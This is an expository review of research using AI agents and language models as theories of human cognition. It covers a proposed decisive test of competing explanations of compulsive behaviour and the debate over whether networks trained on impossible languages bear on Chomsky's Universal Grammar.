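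Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to test for extrapolation. Three compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, but none gave a conclusive result. Two language models coded the studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of them.

### A crucial prediction about compulsive behaviour

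Research on learned helplessness provides an example of a more decisive test. Dogs given shocks they cannot control often fail to escape later shocks that they could avoid. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. But passivity might be the normal response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. The two theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

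Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to stop the shocks. According to the older theory, rats with control learn nothing harmful, so silencing this region should make no difference later. According to the newer one, the region suppresses passivity, so silencing it should make the rats passive. The next day, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

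Schulz and Scheuber design a similar test for compulsive behaviour. It builds on an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy people learned equally well which responses earned rewards. After the experimenters said some rewards were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy people did. One theory is that the patients have weak goal-directed control, because they have a poor record of which response earns what. Another is that their habits are too strong, so a cue triggers the response whatever it earns.

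Suppose researchers adjust the training of an AI agent until it also keeps responding for worthless rewards. It is now a fitted model of the patients' behaviour. This match cannot support either theory over the other, because both predict it and the researchers trained the agent to produce it. They need results on which the theories disagree:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
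| Compare brief and long training | The agent keeps responding after both | It keeps responding only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which reward | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It stops responding for worthless rewards |

The researchers should derive these predictions from what supporters of each theory have published, because a vague theory could be made to fit any result. They should also avoid using any of the three results to adjust the agent. If they choose a version of the agent because its knowledge is poor, the second test can no longer count as evidence of weak goal-directed control.

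If the agent is a language model, its training text probably describes how extended practice creates habits. The agent might therefore reproduce the excess-habit pattern in the first two tests by extrapolating from that text. The researchers can check for this with forecasts. Silencing the pathway is a better test because it changes the network without changing the text the agent receives.

For this test, the researchers need to know that they have found the right pathway and that silencing it does not damage the agent generally. They should check for such damage by testing the agent on unrelated tasks. If the agent has no separate pathway for habits, they cannot run the test.

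Suppose the agent responds for worthless rewards on 80% of trials. Before silencing the pathway, the researchers decide that a response rate below 30% will support excess habit, a rate above 70% will support weak goal-directed control, and anything in between will be inconclusive. They save the agent's weights and run the test. A rate of 77% would support weak goal-directed control as the explanation of this agent's behaviour. To make a claim about the recipe, they would have to repeat the procedure with agents trained from different random starting points.

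Even a clear result would show only that weak goal-directed control can produce this behaviour in a machine. Research on people would have to establish whether it does so in patients. The existing evidence tentatively supports that explanation: the patients knew less than healthy people about which response earned which reward, and five attempts to create strong habits in healthy people through very long training all failed. The agent's results would give psychiatrists a reason to test next whether patients' compulsive responses depend on how long they have practised.

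## What a theory of language must rule out

English speakers turn "The accordion is out in the rain" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences like this could conclude that the first "is" always moves, or that the "is" of the main clause does. The two rules give different results for "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain". Moving the main clause's "is" produces the correct question, "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?", while moving the first "is" produces "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", which English speakers reject.

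Noam Chomsky expects two things of a theory of language. It has descriptive adequacy if it correctly describes what speakers know, for instance that English speakers form a yes-or-no question by moving the main clause's "is" to the front, rather than the first "is" in the sentence. According to an overview on chomsky.info, it has explanatory adequacy if it also shows how such knowledge can arise from the language that children hear. Chomsky argues that children hear too little to rule out all the wrong rules, so they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he calls Universal Grammar. If these constraints kept children from ever considering the first-"is" rule, they would need no evidence against it.

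The same constraints are supposed to explain why human languages resemble one another. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) explain in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that a theory with explanatory adequacy should allow every language that people could have and no others. Allowing impossible languages counts against a theory, however well it describes English.

### Language models as theories of language

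Language models have no built-in grammar, but they write grammatical English. Researchers cannot find out what grammar a model has learned just by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

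Researchers compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". In results that Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb in all cases with plural subjects and 79% of cases with singular ones. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. On SyntaxGym, a larger collection of grammatical tests, a variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%.

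A program that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of one popular collection of paired sentences, so some of the pairs can be judged by a shortcut. In a more severe test, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. That text was consistent both with a rule that verbs agree with their subjects and with a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. The networks still scored "The key to the cabinets is on the table" higher than the version with "are".

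Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, argues that models have learned grammar without any of the constraints that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He also argues that trained models are themselves theories of language. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and who fits this formula to measurements:

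F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If the best-fitting value of α is close to 0, the second law is right, so fitting a parameter has decided between two theories. Piantadosi sees training a language model as a similar search through a vast space of theories, although it is hard to work out which theory the finished network contains.

The difficulty of interpreting the result matters more than this comparison suggests. The physicist knows what α means, so she learns a law from its value. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues also fitted its data almost perfectly, but it had not learned Newton's law. A language model's success shows that its parameters contain some way of predicting English, which need not be the way people use.

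Several linguists replied that models lack distinctions people make. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites Danny Fox and Roni Katzir, who argue that language models do not separate what is correct from what is likely, or competence from performance. The sentence about snails illustrates the first point. Futrell and Mahowald answer that word frequency, length and plausibility also affect people's judgements of grammar, and that careful experiments can separate these influences in models as they do in people.

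Katzir, Lan and Chemla have also argued that models do not learn certain constraints the way people do. For example, English allows "the book that Mary bought and John read" but not "the book that Mary bought and John read the newspaper". Piantadosi cites studies in which GPT models did well on related constraints. A newer model might get every such sentence right, but this would not fully answer Katzir's objection, which is about what a learner can work out from the amount of language a child hears.

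Chomsky objects that these models can learn too much. He compares them to a physicist's theory that "Anything goes", which accommodates impossible laws of nature as well as the real ones. Orr and colleagues made much the same complaint about Centaur. Piantadosi replies that a trained model performs one specific computation, and that no learner is equally good at everything. Older networks can in principle represent the same patterns as newer ones, but they learn language less well. Every type of network therefore has some inductive bias, and researchers can test whether it resembles the human one.

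### Training on impossible languages

In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They linked to a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which networks easily learned singular and plural agreement even when part of each sentence was reversed.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim more thoroughly. They started with BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to be closer in size to what a child encounters, and rewrote every sentence according to an unnatural rule. They then trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. These examples apply some of the rules to "They clean his messy room today":

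| Rule | Example | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | room They today messy clean his | Greatest |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | today clean They room his messy | Next greatest |
| Fixed order within each group of three | his They clean today messy room | Close to English |
| Every other word first, then the rest | They his room clean messy today | Close to English |
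| Whole sentence reversed | today room messy his clean They | Close to its control |
| Plural marker P four places after the verb | They clean his messy room today P | Very close to its control |

The control for the last language put the marker directly after the verb ("They clean P his messy room today"), and the control for the reversed language was in normal order.

Kallini and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps, and the networks trained on normal English did best.

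The differences for the marker languages were so small that the researchers examined these languages separately. The networks predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, but they also learned to predict it four places later. The researchers then inserted a network's internal activity for a plural subject while it was processing a singular one. In all the marker languages, this could make the network predict the plural marker, and the information took a similar route through the network. The network trained on the normal language reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the others. GPT-2 apparently learns the counting rule more slowly but by much the same means.

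Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference for English to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. A network that learns by predicting the next word benefits from this, and people may too, because they also process language word by word.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. The hardest language has no word order to learn, and the next hardest has a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. Any learner would find these harder than English, so the networks' difficulty with them is not evidence of a human-like bias. Bowers and Mitchell give more weight to the finding that networks learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

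The two sides are partly testing different claims. If GPT-2 reliably learns normal English more easily than a structured but impossible language, it does not learn them with "equal facility", even if the difference is small. But a model with human-like biases should have serious trouble with the languages that people cannot learn, and a small delay in learning a counting rule is weak evidence of that.

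Ziv and colleagues cite the linguist Tim Hunter, who objected that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. The control language put a marker directly after the verb, which can itself be described as a counting rule with a count of zero. The comparison may therefore test a preference for short distances rather than for rules based on phrases.

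### Studies in other languages

*Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, extended these experiments to several languages. The models showed some human-like biases, but they did not learn all the real languages more easily than all the impossible ones.

Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. In 28 of the 54 comparisons, the real language was easier on average over the course of training. Chance alone would give about 27. The results depended on the type of change:

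| Change | Real language easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring words | 8 of 9 |
| Reversing the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third words | 2 of 9 |
| The other three changes | 16 of 27 |

Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not systematically separate possible from impossible languages. They found that each language was about as hard for GPT-2 as its own altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every impossible version of the other languages.

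Counting only the direction of each difference gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. The researchers also seem to have trained only one network per data set, since their total of about 81 hours of computing matches 81 data sets at about an hour each, so some of the small differences may come from the random starting point. They acknowledge that their way of dividing text into words, their training settings and the amount of text differed from earlier work and could have changed the results, but they argue that the conclusion should not depend on such details if learning curves really reveal human-like biases.

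*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Near the end of training, small GPT-2 networks had an average loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.81 on reversed text and 1.63 on a language whose negation rule depends on whether a number is odd or even. If these losses are in nats, the networks typically gave the correct next word a probability of about 0.44, 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. The study trained only one network per language.

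All three studies used GPT-2, but reversed text was slightly harder to learn than normal text in the first, usually no harder in the second and much harder in the third. Until someone explains this disagreement, learning speed seems too sensitive to the set-up to show whether a network shares human biases.

Whether reversed English is an impossible language is also debatable. Reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, so a learner that looks for phrases could still find them. Kallini and colleagues accept that reversed English may seem syntactically plausible, though it disrupts other things, such as the relation between a pronoun and the name it refers to. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), which defends Chomsky's position, nevertheless cites networks' success with backward text as evidence that they cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones.

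It is also uncertain whether people can learn impossible languages. Ziv and colleagues and *Large language models are not about natural language* both cite experiments in which people's brains responded differently to possible and impossible grammars, but a difference in brain activity does not show that people cannot learn the impossible ones. Neither Kallini and colleagues nor Ziv and colleagues tested people on the languages they gave to GPT-2.

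### More text and memory than a child

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimated that the most effective language models learned from about a thousand times as much language as a child does. Piantadosi put the ratio at a few thousand or more. This gap weakens what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* calls a possibility proof, the argument that if models can become competent without innate knowledge of language, people don't need it either.

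Bowers develops this objection in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). He argues that networks' training and resources differ so much from a child's that their success tells us little about innate knowledge. In his comment below *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, he says he reviewed a dozen or more studies that used networks to argue against innate knowledge, and none had tested the claim severely. Besides extra text, some networks had easier tasks, information that children lack, or a short-term memory of hundreds or thousands of words. The GPT-2 networks in Ziv and colleagues' study, for example, could refer back to as many as 1,024 tokens.

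He adds three differences that suggest networks lack human biases:

- Children who hear only a degraded language create a well-structured one, but networks do not.
- Networks learn possible and impossible languages with similar ease.
- People learn language best during a critical period in early life, whereas networks have no such period unless researchers build in an extra bias.

The evidence for the second difference is weaker than for the others because results on impossible languages conflict. The third is interesting because adding the bias made the network more like people, and this kind of intervention can test a claim about innate structure.

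Bowers is right that a learner with a thousand times as much evidence as a child cannot show that children learn language without innate knowledge. But such a learner's success does refute some linguists' stronger claim that no general statistical learner could acquire certain structures from text at all. Futrell and Mahowald cite the claim, from a 2015 review, that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone supplied formal structures in advance.

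Researchers have since reduced the difference between the amount of language models are trained on and the amount children hear. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, notes that researchers can train a model on a human lifetime's worth of language, which makes simulations of learning more realistic than earlier ones. Piantadosi cites a study in which models learned most features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words, while further text mainly taught them other things, such as facts about the world. Bowers himself mentions networks that can master syntax from about as much language as a child experiences in a few years. But when Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech addressed to children, the questions the networks produced fitted the incorrect rule, based on word order, better than the correct one, based on clauses.

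This failure does not show that what the networks lack is Universal Grammar. Children also see what people are talking about, and they may have better general methods of learning. Futrell and Mahowald point out that networks with built-in grammatical structure learn somewhat faster but still fall far short of children.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, added a bias differently, by transferring the biases of a Bayesian model to a neural network, which could then learn from a limited amount of natural text. Bowers and Mitchell reply that this did not make the network much more efficient. Experiments like this are still the most direct way to test the dispute, because researchers can give two networks the same text and memory and vary only the bias.

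### Hard limits and soft preferences

If a theory implies that children could learn any language equally well, something else must explain why human languages have so much in common. Roberts and Pashler said that what a theory rules out matters when judging a good fit, and the same is true here. But a theory can make some languages unlikely without forbidding them.

Piantadosi notes that weak biases can produce stable patterns as people pass a language from one generation to the next. Suppose every language forms questions either by a clause-based rule or by counting words. In each generation, a community that counts words has a 1% chance of switching to the clause-based rule, and a community with the clause-based rule has a 0.1% chance of switching the other way. Children almost always learn whichever rule they hear, so an experiment might find hardly any difference. In the long run, however,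 the share of languages with the clause-based rule is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91%

Now suppose linguists examine 20 unrelated languages and find the clause-based rule in all of them. The three theories give this result very different probabilities:

| Theory | Probability of the result |
|---|---|
| Children cannot learn the counting rule | 1 |
| Children slightly prefer the clause-based rule | 0.91^20, or about 0.15 |
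| Neither rule has an advantage | 0.5^20, or about one in a million |

The theory without any preference does very badly, as Chomsky's argument implies, but the strict limit beats the soft preference by a factor of only about seven. With 100 unrelated languages and no exceptions, the factor would be about 14,000, which would be strong evidence for a strict limit or a much stronger preference.

Such evidence is hard to get. Piantadosi cites an estimate that linguists would need about 500 independent languages to establish that a feature is universal, probably more than exist. Researchers have reported exceptions to many proposed universals. At least one language may lack even recursion, the ability to put a clause inside another clause. Kallini and colleagues conclude that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and therefore arrange their examples on a scale.

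Ziv and colleagues reply that some distinctions are clear enough to test. A language may be absent because of history or because it would be awkward to use. Nobody speaks a version of English in which every sentence is repeated four times, but that is not evidence about innate grammar. They therefore concentrate on rules that ignore the hierarchy of phrases. Under Chomsky's theory, people should not be able to acquire a language with such rules as they would a normal language.

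Futrell and Mahowald argue that developments in AI have weakened the case for strict limits on the hypotheses a learner can consider. Researchers used to think that a learner would overfit unless it excluded most hypotheses in advance, but large networks exclude very few and still tend to learn simple patterns. People may still have strict innate limits, but the need to generalise no longer implies that they do.

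A soft preference explains something only if it makes some languages less likely than others, and researchers should specify it without adjusting it to fit existing languages. Information locality is one candidate. Another is a preference for rules whose result rarely changes when one small part of the input does. Parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even, are the opposite, because adding one item always changes the result. Such rules are hard for transformers to learn and seem to be absent from human languages, apart from rare cases such as "not not not wearing a tie".

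These preferences and Universal Grammar sometimes make different predictions. A marker four places after the verb barely disrupts information locality, so a learner guided only by locality should find it almost as easy as a marker directly after the verb. But a child who considers only rules based on phrases should not learn the four-place rule in the normal way. Researchers cannot raise children on such a language, but they could teach small invented languages to children and adults and compare how quickly the learners pick up each rule. They would also have to check whether successful learners are using the rule as part of a language or consciously counting words.
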